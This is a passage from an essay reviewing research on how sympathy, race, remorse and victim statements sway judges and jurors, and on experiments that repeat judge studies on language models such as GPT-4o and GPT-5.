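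Sympathetic litigants did not always do better. In an earlier version for 60 Ohio appellate judges, the plaintiff was either an armed robber or a Catholic nun arrested at an antiwar protest. The nun did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials treated the two marijuana defendants almost identically, but there were only 36 of them. Experience with the subject does not reliably prevent the effect, since the bankruptcy judges' decisions still shifted by 20 points on a question they face routinely.

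The bankruptcy result is also the weakest evidence of bias, because someone who borrows to nurse her mother may be less likely to have planned never to repay, and fraud depends partly on that intention. Wistrich and colleagues concede this but argue that none of the other five cases has the same problem. That seems right for the forged visa and the strip search. But most of the pairs differed in several ways, such as age, job, criminal record and health, so the results can't show which detail moved the judges.

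These experiments bear on an old dispute about judges. Formalist judging means deciding by the legal rule alone, and realist judging means letting fairness, sympathy or policy affect the result. Wistrich and colleagues think their results fit a "tame" realism, in which judges follow clear law and respond to sympathy only when the law is unclear. Their cases test only the second half of that claim, because every one of them involved a close or vague legal question. (Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, and later Daniel Klerman and Spamann, gave judges longer case files in experiments that researchers have since repeated on language models.)

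Maroney (2019), in *Why Choose?*, argues that heart versus head is a false choice. She has a point about discretionary decisions, where attention to a person's suffering can be part of deciding well. Her argument is harder to extend to interpreting a statute, because the judge is also deciding for every later defendant. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that judges are often excellent decision makers but tend to rule more favourably for people they find sympathetic.

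### Jurors and hardship

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that juries had heard. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of them. Kalven and Zeisel traced roughly a fifth of the disagreements to the jurors' sympathies, which would be about 4% of all the trials. They thought jurors seldom defied clear evidence and were more likely to resolve doubts about the facts in line with their own values, often without realising it.

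Most later evidence comes from mock jurors, who read or watch an invented case and then give a verdict or sentence. *When mitigation evidence makes a difference* (Barnett, Brodsky and Davis, 2004) studied psychological evidence in capital sentencing. Its participants were "death-qualified", meaning that their views on the death penalty would not have excluded them from a capital jury. They leaned towards a life sentence when the defendant had untreated schizophrenia with severe delusions, or when his parents had severely abused him. *Lockett* and *Eddings* allow jurors to consider either fact, so the result is not a sign of bias. Judges respond to similar evidence. Lisa Aspinwall, Teneille Brown and James Tabery (2012) asked 181 American state judges to sentence a fictional man with psychopathy for assault. Judges who also read a biological explanation of the disorder gave him an average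 of 12.8 years, compared with 13.9 years from those who did not.

Mitigating evidence can fail once jurors deliberate. Margaret Stevenson, Bette Bottoms and Shari Diamond (2010) analysed mock jurors' deliberations about a defendant who had suffered abuse as a child and drank heavily. Jurors often dismissed this history, and some treated it as a reason for a harsher sentence. That can be rational, since the same childhood can make a defendant seem both less to blame and more dangerous.

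People also care about who caused the hardship. Heath, Stone and colleagues (2003), in *Yes, I did it, but don't blame me*, asked 43 people to rate 15 excuses, including steroid use. Raters tended to find an excuse persuasive if the defendant seemed to have little control over the crime and over the condition that led to it. Persuasive excuses tended to go with shorter sentences and more recommendations of treatment. With so few raters, the results give only a rough picture of opinion.

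Heath, Grannermann and Thompson (2009), in *Perceptions of excuse defenses*, later varied the excuse itself by changing how far the defendant had brought his condition on himself. They also varied how respectable the victim was and how serious the assault was. Mock jurors gave more guilty verdicts when the condition was largely self-inflicted. Only the seriousness of the assault directly affected the sentence. The other factors affected it by changing how responsible the defendant seemed for the attack. These results broadly fit the second of the four questions, about control and motive. If Dana had gambled away her rent money, most people would probably, and reasonably, treat the deadline as less of an excuse.

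Participants held less respectable victims more responsible for the attack. This is more troubling, because a victim's reputation does not make them partly responsible for being assaulted.

### Why a hard childhood lowers blame

Philip Robbins, a philosopher at the University of Missouri, has run several experiments on why people's histories change how others judge them. In two of these, which Palo Alto University's *I was Born this Way* summarises, Robbins and Paul Litton told 244 and 387 participants about offenders with a disorder that predisposed them to antisocial behaviour. Some participants read that the disorder was genetic, and others that it came from childhood abuse or an accident. The environmental causes lowered blame, but the genetic cause did not, compared with giving no cause.

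That difference is odd if people reduce blame because they think the offender had less control, since nobody chooses their genes or their parents' violence. Robbins and Litton had predicted it from a theory called moral typecasting, which holds that the more people see someone as a victim, the less they see that person as responsible for what he does. Under this theory, abuse makes a child a victim but genes do not, because nobody existed to be harmed before the genes were in place. Robbins and Litton also predicted that deliberate abuse would lower blame more than an accident would, but it did not.

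Robbins, Alvear and Litton (2021), in *Good deeds and hard knocks*, found that people praise good deeds more when the person doing them was once a victim. This conflicts with typecasting, which also implies that former victims should get less praise, because it treats them as less responsible for anything they do. Participants read about a woman who regularly helped strangers, and praised her more if she had overcome childhood abuse and neglect than if she had grown up with loving parents. The effect was modest in both a study of 348 people (d = 0.45) and a second of 400 (d = 0.39). The best explanation they found is that people think kindness takes more effort after a hard childhood.

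Robbins and Fernando Alvear then studied praise and blame together, as Neuroscience News reports in *Is Childhood Adversity A Lens for Moral Judgments?* Two of their three studies, each with 275 participants, measured blame, and in both, participants blamed the character less when he had suffered abuse and neglect. This was partly because they thought his bad conduct expressed less of who he really was. They also thought his good conduct expressed more of who he was. When the character was a woman, the effect on blame remained but the effect on praise disappeared.

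This "true self" explanation is close to Strawson's account of excuses, in which an act deserves less resentment if it doesn't express the attitude it seemed to. It also seems too generous, because an observer who thinks childhood shaped someone's bad deeds should, to be consistent, think it shaped the good ones too. So people may blame a sufferer less partly because they want to see that person kindly, and not only because they judge that the person had less control.

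Blame can also change without a matching change in punishment. In *How information about perpetrators' nature and nurture influences assessments of their character*, Lynch, Lane and colleagues (2019) told participants about a baby whom a hospital had accidentally given to the wrong parents. The child later threw rocks at other children. In the first of three studies, with 167 participants, a bad home made people rate the child's character as worse but did not measurably change the punishment they chose. The other two studies, about different kinds of wrongdoing, also found no effect on punishment.

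These results don't flatly contradict Robbins and Litton's. The punishments were already mild, such as a time-out or losing some toys, which left little room for mercy, and the study could reliably detect only medium-sized effects. Robbins and Litton think their own result was stronger than some earlier ones because they described the abuse in detail. But a detailed account is both better evidence and more moving, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the emotion.

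The best-known replication of typecasting supports only a narrow part of the theory. Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral typecasting*, found that people hold an adult more responsible for harming a baby than a baby for harming an adult. A large international project repeated this in 2018 and found a slightly larger effect (d = 0.95, compared with 0.80 in the original). But almost any theory of responsibility predicts that result, and it doesn't establish that a sad past excuses an adult.

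### Looks, race and class

Ronald Mazzella and Alan Feingold (1994) combined the experiments then available on defendants' and victims' characteristics. On average, mock jurors were somewhat more lenient towards defendants who were attractive, female or of high social status, though not for some crimes. The defendant's race had no overall effect, although mock jurors punished Black defendants more harshly for negligent homicide and white defendants more harshly for economic crimes.

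The exceptions can be partly explained. Harold Sigall and Nancy Ostrove (1975) asked 120 students to sentence a woman for either burglary or a swindle. For the burglary, the attractive woman got an average of 2.8 years and the unattractive one 5.2. For the swindle, in which she had charmed a man out of his money, the attractive woman got a slightly longer sentence, about 5.5 years against 4.4. Good looks would have helped her commit the swindle, so participants may have treated them as evidence about the offence.

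Later work has made the attractiveness effect look less dependable. The Conversation reports that laboratory studies still tend to find lighter punishment for attractive people for most crimes, but not in every experiment. Studies of real cases differ on whether the advantage appears at conviction or sentencing. Stewart (1980), in *Defendant’s Attractiveness as a Factor in the Outcome of Criminal Trials*, had observers rate 74 defendants in court. The more attractive ones received lighter sentences, but looks had no significant relationship with conviction. Scientific American describes a study by Kevin Beaver and colleagues that used attractiveness ratings of nearly 8,800 young Americans. In that study, attractive women were less likely to face arrest and conviction, but their sentences were no lighter, and attractive men had no advantage at any stage.

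In experiments, the average effect of a defendant's race depends on the juror's race. Tara Mitchell and colleagues (2005) combined 34 experiments on verdicts and 16 on sentences. Mock jurors were slightly harsher towards defendants of another race than towards those of their own, with d of about 0.09 for verdicts and 0.19 for sentences. Both are below Cohen's threshold for a small effect. Naming a defendant's race may alert participants to an experiment's purpose, and those who want to appear fair can then adjust their judgments.

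### Angry and sad victims

Bandes objected that victim impact statements tend to arouse a desire for vengeance. Schweitzer, Wilkowski and colleagues (2017) tested a similar claim in *The Impact of Angry Versus Sad Victim Impact Statements* by showing 581 death-qualified participants the sentencing stage of a capital trial with an angry statement, a sad one or none. Only the angry statement made a death sentence more likely. Participants who felt angry were also more likely to choose death.

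This fits her objection, although it suggests that angry statements are a greater danger than sad ones. The difference matters when designing a test, because an account described only as "emotional" could push a juror in quite different directions depending on the emotion.

Other evidence suggests that these statements have a limited effect overall. *The Effects of Impact Statements on Jurors' Decisions* reports an experiment that varied a victim impact statement, a statement about what the defendant's execution would mean to others, and the strength of the case for each sentence. Neither kind of statement strongly influenced the mock jurors. The strength of the evidence and the jurors' view of the defendant predicted their decisions much better.

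Theodore Eisenberg, Stephen Garvey and Martin Wells (2003) found something similar in interviews with former capital jurors in South Carolina. Victim impact evidence was not significantly related to the sentence. Prosecutors decide when to use such evidence, though, so the cases with and without it may differ in other ways.

Experimenters may also have used stronger statements than jurors usually hear. Bryan Myers and colleagues (2018) analysed transcripts of real capital trials and concluded, according to Palo Alto University's *Letting them speak*, that victims' statements are much less inflammatory than people commonly assume. The angry version in an experiment may be realistic for some trials but not typical.

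### Remorse

A defendant who seems sorry usually gets a lighter sentence. In another study of South Carolina jurors, *But Was He Sorry?* (1998), Eisenberg, Garvey and Wells found that jurors who believed the defendant felt remorse were more likely to choose a life sentence, unless they thought the killing was extremely vicious. Scott Sundby (1998) interviewed capital jurors in California, and around two-thirds of those whose juries chose death mentioned the defendant's lack of remorse as a reason.

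It is difficult to know whether jurors' impressions of remorse shaped their sentencing decisions or the reverse. The interviews took place after the trials, and a juror who had already decided on a death sentence may remember a blank face as a cold one. Bandes, in *Remorse and Criminal Justice* (2016), found no good evidence that people can identify remorse from someone's face or bearing. A juror's belief that the defendant is sorry could therefore be accurate, or it could mostly reflect medication, fear, culture or the juror's existing opinion.

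An apology made before the verdict can also count as a confession. Most American states address this problem in medicine with "apology laws", which stop patients from using at least some of a doctor's expressions of sympathy as evidence in a malpractice case. Denying guilt at trial also has a drawback, as Sundby found that jurors tend to distrust an apology that comes only after they have convicted. An experiment on remorse therefore has to specify at what stage the defendant speaks.

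### Records of real cases

The best-known archival study concerns the victim's race. David Baldus and his colleagues examined more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s and recorded hundreds of details about each. Courts imposed the death penalty in 11% of cases with a white victim and 1% of cases with a Black victim. After the researchers adjusted for 39 non-racial factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white.

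The 4.3 figure multiplies the odds of a death sentence, not the probability, though people often read it as "4.3 times as likely". If the chance of a death sentence was 10% with a Black victim, multiplying the odds by 4.3 would raise it to about 32%, not 43%. The difference was concentrated in moderately serious murders, where the rates were 34% with a white victim and 14% with a Black one. The victim's race made little difference in the least and most serious murders. This is the pattern Kalven and Zeisel described for jurors, who acted on their values mainly when the case left them room to do so.

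Part of the disparity came from prosecutors, who sought the death penalty in 70% of cases with a Black defendant and a white victim, but in only 15% of cases where both were Black. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, relied on the study in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). The Supreme Court assumed that the statistics were valid but rejected his claim by five votes to four, because they did not prove that anyone had intentionally discriminated in his case.

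That ruling doesn't undermine the statistical finding, which other researchers have largely supported. The US General Accounting Office reviewed 28 studies of capital cases in 1990, and 82% of them found that the victim's race influenced the charge or the sentence. Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau (2020) followed the Georgia defendants to the end of their cases and found that, before any adjustment, executions were about 17 times as common among those who had killed white victims. These records can't rule out unrecorded differences between cases, such as how convincing the witnesses were. But to explain a gap this large, an unrecorded difference would have to be closely linked to the victim's race and have a large effect on the sentence.

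The Capital Jury Project, which began in the early 1990s, interviewed 1,198 people who had served as jurors in 353 capital trials across 14 states. About half said they had decided on the punishment before the sentencing stage began, with three in ten favouring death and two in ten favouring life. If that is accurate, much of the defendant's life story reached those jurors after they had made up their minds.

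Garvey (1998) asked the project's South Carolina jurors which facts would make them less likely to vote for death. Nearly three-quarters chose intellectual disability, a little over half chose a history of mental illness, and just over a third chose serious childhood abuse. *An Overview of Significant Findings from the Capital* (2021) lists other common themes: humanising the defendant helps, many jurors don't understand what to do with mitigating evidence, and lingering doubt about guilt is a frequent reason for choosing life. Lingering doubt concerns the first of the four questions, what probably happened, and not sympathy. Jurors may misremember or tidy up their reasons, so the interviews are better evidence of what people think should count than of what changed their votes.

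The US Sentencing Commission's *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023) compared federal sentences from 2017 to 2021, adjusting for the guideline range and other recorded factors. Black men received sentences 13.4% longer than white men, and Hispanic men 11.2% longer. Most of the difference came from judges choosing between probation and prison. Among men who went to prison, the gaps were 4.7% and 1.9%. Women's sentences were 29.2% shorter than men's.

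The Commission warns against treating these figures as proof of discrimination by judges, because its data omit relevant facts such as employment history and family circumstances. This caution matters especially for women, because a court may properly consider that a prison sentence would leave children without their main carer, and more women than men are main carers. A low figure would not prove fairness either, because prosecutors choose the charges that help determine the guideline range.

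*Race, Class, and Criminal Adjudication* (2024), a meta-analysis of American studies by Christopher Ferguson and Sven Smith, lowers the estimates further. It found an average correlation of 0.054 between being Black rather than white and receiving a harsher outcome, which Ferguson and Smith considered too small to distinguish from statistical noise. For two groups of equal size and an outcome that happens half the time, that correlation is a gap of about five percentage points, which would affect many people if it were real. The result weakens the claim that race has a large effect on adjudication for every kind of crime. But an average across many offences can't rule out the much larger effect of the victim's race in moderately serious Georgia murders.

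### Archives and mock juries

Court records involve real defendants and real consequences, but nobody assigns the facts of a case at random. Suppose burglars who had hard childhoods get shorter sentences. The court may have responded to the childhoods, or the lawyers who brought them up may have been more thorough in other ways. An experimenter can show every participant the same crime, evidence and lawyer, and change only the defendant's childhood. For the reasons Dafoe and colleagues set out, this still doesn't show whether participants reacted to the information about the childhood or to the feeling it evoked.

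Mock jury studies leave out much of a real trial. Participants are often students or paid online volunteers who read a page or two, never see the defendant and answer alone. Real jurors hear witnesses for days or weeks, receive instructions from a judge and have to persuade one another. It isn't clear which way these differences bias the results. Seeing a person weep could strengthen sympathy, while long deliberation and the fear of convicting an innocent person could weaken it. The safest findings are therefore those that appear in studies of both mock and real juries. The best example is probably that extra-legal factors have more influence in close cases.

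The table matches the main factors to the four questions: (1) what probably happened, (2) control, knowledge or motive, (3) punishment or mercy but not guilt, and (4) the reader's feelings alone.

| Factor | Direction | Size | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeable party, unclear law (judges) | Rulings favour that party | 11 to 34 points; h from 0.21 to 0.74 | Mostly 4; 2 in the bankruptcy case |
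| Desperate motive (federal judges) | Shorter sentence | About two and a half months | 2 and 3 |
| Severe mental illness | Towards life in capital cases | Just over half of interviewed jurors said it would count | 2 and 3 |
| Childhood abuse | Less blame; mixed effect on punishment | Just over a third of interviewed jurors said it would count | 2 and 3; 4 if only the telling is sadder |
| Self-inflicted condition | More guilty verdicts | Direction clearer than size | 2 |
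| Attractive defendant | Usually more lenient | Small on average; reversed for some crimes | 4, unless looks aided the crime |
| Juror of another race | Slightly harsher | d about 0.09 for verdicts, 0.19 for sentences | 4 |
| Angry victim statement | Towards death | Clear in one experiment with 581 people | 4; any new harm it reports is 3 |
| Sad victim statement | Little or no shift | No reliable effect | 4; any new harm it reports is 3 |
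| Remorse | Lighter sentence, but may sound like a confession before the verdict | Mainly from interviews; weaker for vicious killings | 3, and 1 if it admits the act |
| White victim in a capital case | Towards death | Odds 4.3 times as high; 34% against 14% in mid-range cases | 4 |
| Black male offender (federal courts) | Longer sentence than for white men | 13.4% overall; 4.7% among those imprisoned | 4, unless unrecorded facts explain it |
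| Female offender (federal courts) | Shorter sentence than for men | 29.2% | 4, but 3 where she cares for children |

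## Judge experiments repeated on language models

Two teams of researchers each gave American judges a nearly full case file, with briefs, statutes and earlier rulings, and varied both the law and how sympathetic the parties seemed. Posner and Saran repeated the first experiment on a language model in *Judge AI* (2026) and the second in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). In the first experiment, the judges' votes depended on who the defendant was, while the model's depended on the law. In the second, sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges or the model.

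### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016) adapted the real appeal of Momčilo Perišić in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. Perišić had led the Yugoslav army's general staff while the army supported a Bosnian Serb army that was attacking Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. Its appeals chamber overturned the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes.

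Thirty-one US federal judges had up to 55 minutes to decide a lightly fictionalised version of the case. The study's *Online Appendix* (2026) reproduces the briefs and the agreed facts. The parties agreed that the defendant knew about the crimes, and the prosecution conceded that he had not aimed his help at them. The only question of law left was whether aiding and abetting requires specific direction, which would mean he should go free.

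Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied two things, one of which was the defendant. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croatian general whose lawyers conveyed his "deep regret at all bloodshed in this tragic war" and who later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serbian general who had done much the same things but showed no remorse, publicly ridiculed the tribunal and later chaired the United Serbia Party.

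The other variable was the precedent, an earlier ruling by the same appeals chamber. In *Šainović*, the chamber held that specific direction is not required, which supports upholding the conviction. In *Vasiljević*, it described aiding and abetting as acts "specifically directed" to assist a crime, which supports reversing the conviction.

A formalist should favor the outcome the precedent supports, whoever the defendant is. But the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, who upheld Vuković's conviction much more often than Horvat's. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. Spamann and Klöhn later ran the experiment with 91 elite US law students. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports that the students followed the precedent and that the defendant's character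 made no clear difference.

### The same appeal with GPT-4o as judge

Posner and Saran used GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began, and told it in the system prompt that it was an appeals judge at the tribunal. They ran each of the four combinations 25 times at a temperature of 0.7, for 100 decisions. GPT-4o could take in only 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and the trial judgment alone ran to about 229,000, so they first had the model summarise the trial judgment and the precedent. They gave it the agreed facts, the briefs and the statute word for word.

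The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. These rates follow from the gaps between groups that Posner and Saran report.

| | Precedent for conviction | Precedent for reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Horvat (remorseful) | Judges 40%, students 91%, GPT-4o 100% | Judges 83%, students 60%, GPT-4o 80% |
| Vuković (defiant) | Judges 100%, students 92%, GPT-4o 96% | Judges 88%, students 61%, GPT-4o 72% |

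The top left cell is the most informative because the law favours conviction and sympathy favours acquittal. GPT-4o upheld Horvat's conviction all 25 times, a rate 60 percentage points higher than the judges', which is a very large difference (h = 1.77). In the other three cells, the model's and the judges' rates differed by at most 16 points.

Averaged over both defendants, GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported conviction and 76% when it supported reversal. Averaged over both precedents, it upheld Horvat's conviction 90% of the time and Vuković's 84%. This small difference goes against Horvat, the sympathetic defendant, but chance could easily explain it. With 50 runs for each man, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points either way. The experiment rules out leniency towards Horvat on anything like the scale shown by the judges, who upheld his conviction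 56% of the time and Vuković's 93%, but it could have missed leniency of a few points.

GPT-4o was also an imperfect formalist, upholding about three-quarters of convictions even when the precedent supported reversal, a higher share than the students upheld. Posner and Saran suspect that the model is biased towards affirming because most real appeals fail and it presumably learned from records of them.

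When Posner and Saran later repeated all 100 runs with the same seeds, which are numbers meant to fix the model's random choices, 24 individual verdicts changed, but the overall pattern was the same. Independent runs with the same verdict rates would differ in about 20 cases, so the seeds seem to have fixed very little.

### Other models, and the problem of the summaries

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 more times, using GPT-4o at two other temperatures and six other models at two temperatures each. The results were closer to the students' than to the judges' in 12 of the 14 repeats, all except the two that used GPT-4.1.

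"Closer to the students" is a loose description, though. Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed from the students' by 33 points on average, and from the judges' by about 60. A model that followed the precedent every time would show roughly the same gaps, and the students certainly didn't follow it every time.

Four of the eight versions of the experiment that used full documents produced a sympathy effect, but none of the seven that used summaries did. Llama 4 Scout favoured Horvat at both temperatures, GPT-4.1 favoured him at one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured Vuković at one. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries left out the subtle details that made Horvat sympathetic. But they also say that those details were only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. Shortening the other documents should, if anything, have made the details more prominent.

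No model ran in both formats, so the difference could equally come from the models. Posner and Saran list Llama 4 Scout as a reasoning model in this paper but not in their second one. If the second paper's label is right, no reasoning model favoured Horvat.

### Attempts to make GPT-4o judge like a human

Posner and Saran also changed the prompt to try to make GPT-4o's decisions more like the judges'. They first asked it to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 in three conditions and 17 in the fourth, so it predicted that the precedent and the defendant would have almost no effect.

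Next they told the model that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is, and that it should too. The defendant still made no significant difference, and GPT-4o upheld convictions more often than before. In its rationales, it mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work but dismissed it. In one, it wrote that the work "might evoke some degree of sympathy" but did not negate his culpability. Oddly, the instruction also removed the effect of the precedent. That change, which was unconnected with sympathy, brought the model's rates slightly closer to the judges', with an average gap of 18 points instead of 21.

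Posner and Saran then gave GPT-4o Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), in which five fictional judges with different philosophies try cavers who killed and ate a companion while trapped. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. But when they told it to adopt each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. As a "legal realist", it gave practical reasons for enforcing the rule.

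Asking GPT-4o to imagine itself as a participant in a social science experiment changed little. Asking it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar did produce a sympathy effect (p = 0.012), which Posner and Saran regard as a step towards behaving like the human judges. By their description, however, the model was more likely to endorse the conviction of Horvat, the sympathetic defendant, whereas the judges did the reverse. Unless that is a slip in the paper, the prompt made GPT-4o more sensitive to the defendant but harsher on Horvat. Posner and Saran had also tried several other prompts by then, so one result at this significance level is less surprising. In the abstract of the first version of *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) reported "no success" in making the model act more like a human judge, and that still seems a fair summary.

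### How much the judges' votes can support

The comparison is limited by the small sample of 31 judges. The percentages in the table's left column represent 4 of 10 judges upholding the conviction in the top cell and 7 of 7 in the bottom cell. Those in the right column represent 5 of 6 and 7 of 8. Seven judges reversed Horvat's conviction and one reversed Vuković's. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. If one of the seven had upheld the conviction, the figure would be about 8%.

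Spamann and Klöhn had already changed three judges' votes from reversing to upholding, because those judges had given reasons for upholding. The original paper's abstract gives a 45 percent gap between the defendants, but the gap in the corrected data is 37 points.

Nearly all of that gap between Horvat and Vuković comes from the judges who read the precedent for conviction. Judges were also more willing to free Horvat when the precedent was against him than when it favoured him. Sympathy can't explain this, because a favourable precedent would have made it easier for a sympathetic judge to free him. Posner and Saran call the result anomalous and think the small sample may account for it. The 60-point gap with GPT-4o, the most striking number in the comparison, comes from the same ten judges and is therefore one of the least reliable.

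Later work makes the judges' weak response to precedent more credible. Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges in seven countries. They could barely detect an effect of precedent, and estimated that it was smaller than the effect of irrelevant facts about the defendant. That comparison doesn't show how large the effect of those facts was, so it can't confirm a gap of 37 points. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, reviewed the few experiments that had measured the effect of law directly and called that effect "puzzlingly weak".

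Still, the precedent in the war-crimes appeal was only persuasive, so judges could lawfully depart from it, and Spamann and Klöhn themselves called it weak. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave the case to 48 judges in China and added a precedent that strongly favoured the defendant. Of the judges who read it, 60% reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% in the groups that read weaker rulings. Chinese courts are not allowed to cite most earlier cases as a basis for their judgments, so this is good evidence that a clear enough precedent influences judges even where the legal system discourages relying on precedent.

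Posner and Saran raise another objection, that remorse may be relevant to guilt because a man who regrets the bloodshed perhaps never intended it. They note that no judge made this argument. The parties had agreed on what Horvat knew and disputed only a general point of law, so his regret could properly affect his sentence but had little relevance to his conviction.

Horvat's nationality is a bigger problem. The *Online Appendix* shows that he also worked with NATO to enforce a no-fly zone against Serbian violations. American judges may have favoured him more because he was an ally than because he was remorseful, and the experiment can't separate these two motives.

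As Posner and Saran acknowledge, runs of GPT-4o differ only by chance, while human judges differ in experience and outlook. A hundred runs are therefore not equivalent to a sample of 100 judges. To learn how GPT-4o would decide other appeals, researchers need to test it on more cases rather than add runs.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

In *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a much more ordinary dispute. Beatrice Parker suffers severe injuries in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000. The judge has to decide only which state's law applies.

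Which state's law applies depends on where the judge sits. Wyoming has a firm rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard that favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. In two rulings in the case file, South Dakota's highest court had chosen the law of the state where both parties lived. The accident always happened in one of the two states while both parties lived in the other, so Wyoming's rule and South Dakota's standard gave opposite answers. Klerman and Spamann also made either Parker or Rodgers more sympathetic, through details such as working as a paramedic or dealing drugs. Together, these variations produced eight versions of the case.

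The judges reached the legally correct answer 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the complete file in a single prompt, 25 times for each version, and all 200 answers were correct.

Neither the judges nor GPT-5 measurably favoured the sympathetic party. GPT-5 applied the cap, which helps the defendant, in exactly half of its decisions whichever party was sympathetic. The judges applied it in 10 of 30 cases with a sympathetic defendant and 9 of 31 with a sympathetic plaintiff. This difference of four percentage points has a margin of error of about 23 points, so it doesn't rule out an effect on the judges as large as the 16 points Wistrich and colleagues found in their forged-visa case. An effect of 37 points, as in the war-crimes appeal, is unlikely.

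This makes it hard to defend a general claim that judges are swayed by sympathy and models are not. The better evidence that sympathy influences judges is still the much larger set of experiments by Wistrich and colleagues, which none of these studies repeated on a model. The leading models did differ from the judges in both cases in how closely they followed the legal materials.

The judges still leaned towards full compensation. They chose Nebraska law, which allowed it, in 69% of cases, although that law was correct in only 54%. In a summary published on a legal blog (Lutzi, 2023, *Law Matters*), Klerman and Spamann describe this as some bias in favour of plaintiffs. Posner and Saran think many judges consider it unjust to cap a badly injured person's damages, and they distinguish this moral view from sympathy for a party. The experiment can't test that distinction, because all eight versions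 contained the same gruesome account of Parker's injuries. Compassion for her could have affected every version equally, in which case comparing them would not reveal it.

The figure of 52% may also be unfair to the judges. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, because it allows a court to weigh several kinds of connection with each state. Under Wyoming's clearer rule, 10 of 13 judges gave the correct answer, and two of the other three relied on an exception for public policy. However, of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer under South Dakota's standard, 14 made a plain mistake. They looked at where the parties lived by the time of the trial, but the law concerns where they lived at the time of the accident.

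Accuracy varied widely among other models. Gemini 3 Pro also gave the correct answer every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79%, Llama 4 Maverick in 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 in 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it chose the parties' home state every time, which is correct in South Dakota but not in Wyoming.

None of these models favoured the sympathetic party, but some avoided the cap on damages, as the judges had. GPT-4o wrongly chose Nebraska law 21 times, and seven of those rulings cited the absence of a cap as a reason. None of the 17 judges who made the same choice mentioned it. The effect on the victim's compensation may therefore have influenced some models, even though the parties' characters did not.

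### Why the models might judge this way

Posner and Saran's main explanation is that language models learn from text, and judges' published opinions present each decision as the application of a rule. If sympathy influences judges but never appears in their opinions, a model trained on those opinions would learn how judges justify their decisions but not how sympathy affects them. In the war-crimes appeal, 61% of the judges cited precedent in their reasons, although precedent had no detectable effect on their votes, and none mentioned sympathy. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its rationales. One judge in the car case did mention sympathy, when commenting on how little the two awards differed.

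*Silicon Formalism* raises a second possibility, that developers have deliberately trained their models to respect the law. The experiments don't test either explanation, but comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version would help test them. The first explanation also doesn't easily explain why Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 sometimes favoured Horvat, since they presumably learned from similar texts.

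Posner and Saran reject the idea that GPT-4o is simply a better judge than the humans, because it voted like the students, and few people think students make better judges than professionals. That argument seems weak. Students may have worse judgment in general and still be better at ignoring a defendant's biography when the only question is one of law. (Whether a judge ought to ignore it is a separate question.)

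The experiments, or the real Perišić case, might also have been in the models' training data. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o which paper the materials came from, it could not identify it. This is weak evidence that the paper was absent from the training data, because a model can learn from a text without being able to name it. The verdicts are better evidence that GPT-4o was not copying the real appeal, since it usually upheld the conviction and the real appeals chamber overturned it.

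A simpler explanation for GPT-5's perfect record is that the law was clear to it. Wistrich and colleagues thought that judges respond to sympathy mainly when the law is unclear. If the same is true of models, sympathy would not be expected to change the decision in a case that GPT-5 decides correctly 200 times out of 200. Results from the war-crimes appeal hint that it is true of models. In the newer models that responded to the defendant, Posner and Saran found that the effect came largely from cases where the precedent supported reversal, which were also the cases where the models' verdicts varied most.

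## Hardship stories when the rule is explicit

If clear law leaves little room for sympathy, a hardship story should not change a decision that a fixed threshold settles. GPT-5's perfect record in the car case fits that idea, but Posner and Saran varied only the parties' characters, and nobody in the case file begged for an exception. In Chun and Elkins's experiments, borrowers, students and patients beg for exceptions.

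### Eight points short of a mortgage

In the mortgage case, the applicant meets every requirement except the credit score, which is 672 when the minimum is 680. Debts take up 38.5% of income, below the limit of 40%, and the income documents are in order. Neither the hardship story nor the neutral passage changes the score, so the model should approve the mortgage only in the version that raises the score to 700. The rules also make hardship stories inadmissible, and the standard prompt includes an instruction to ignore the story.

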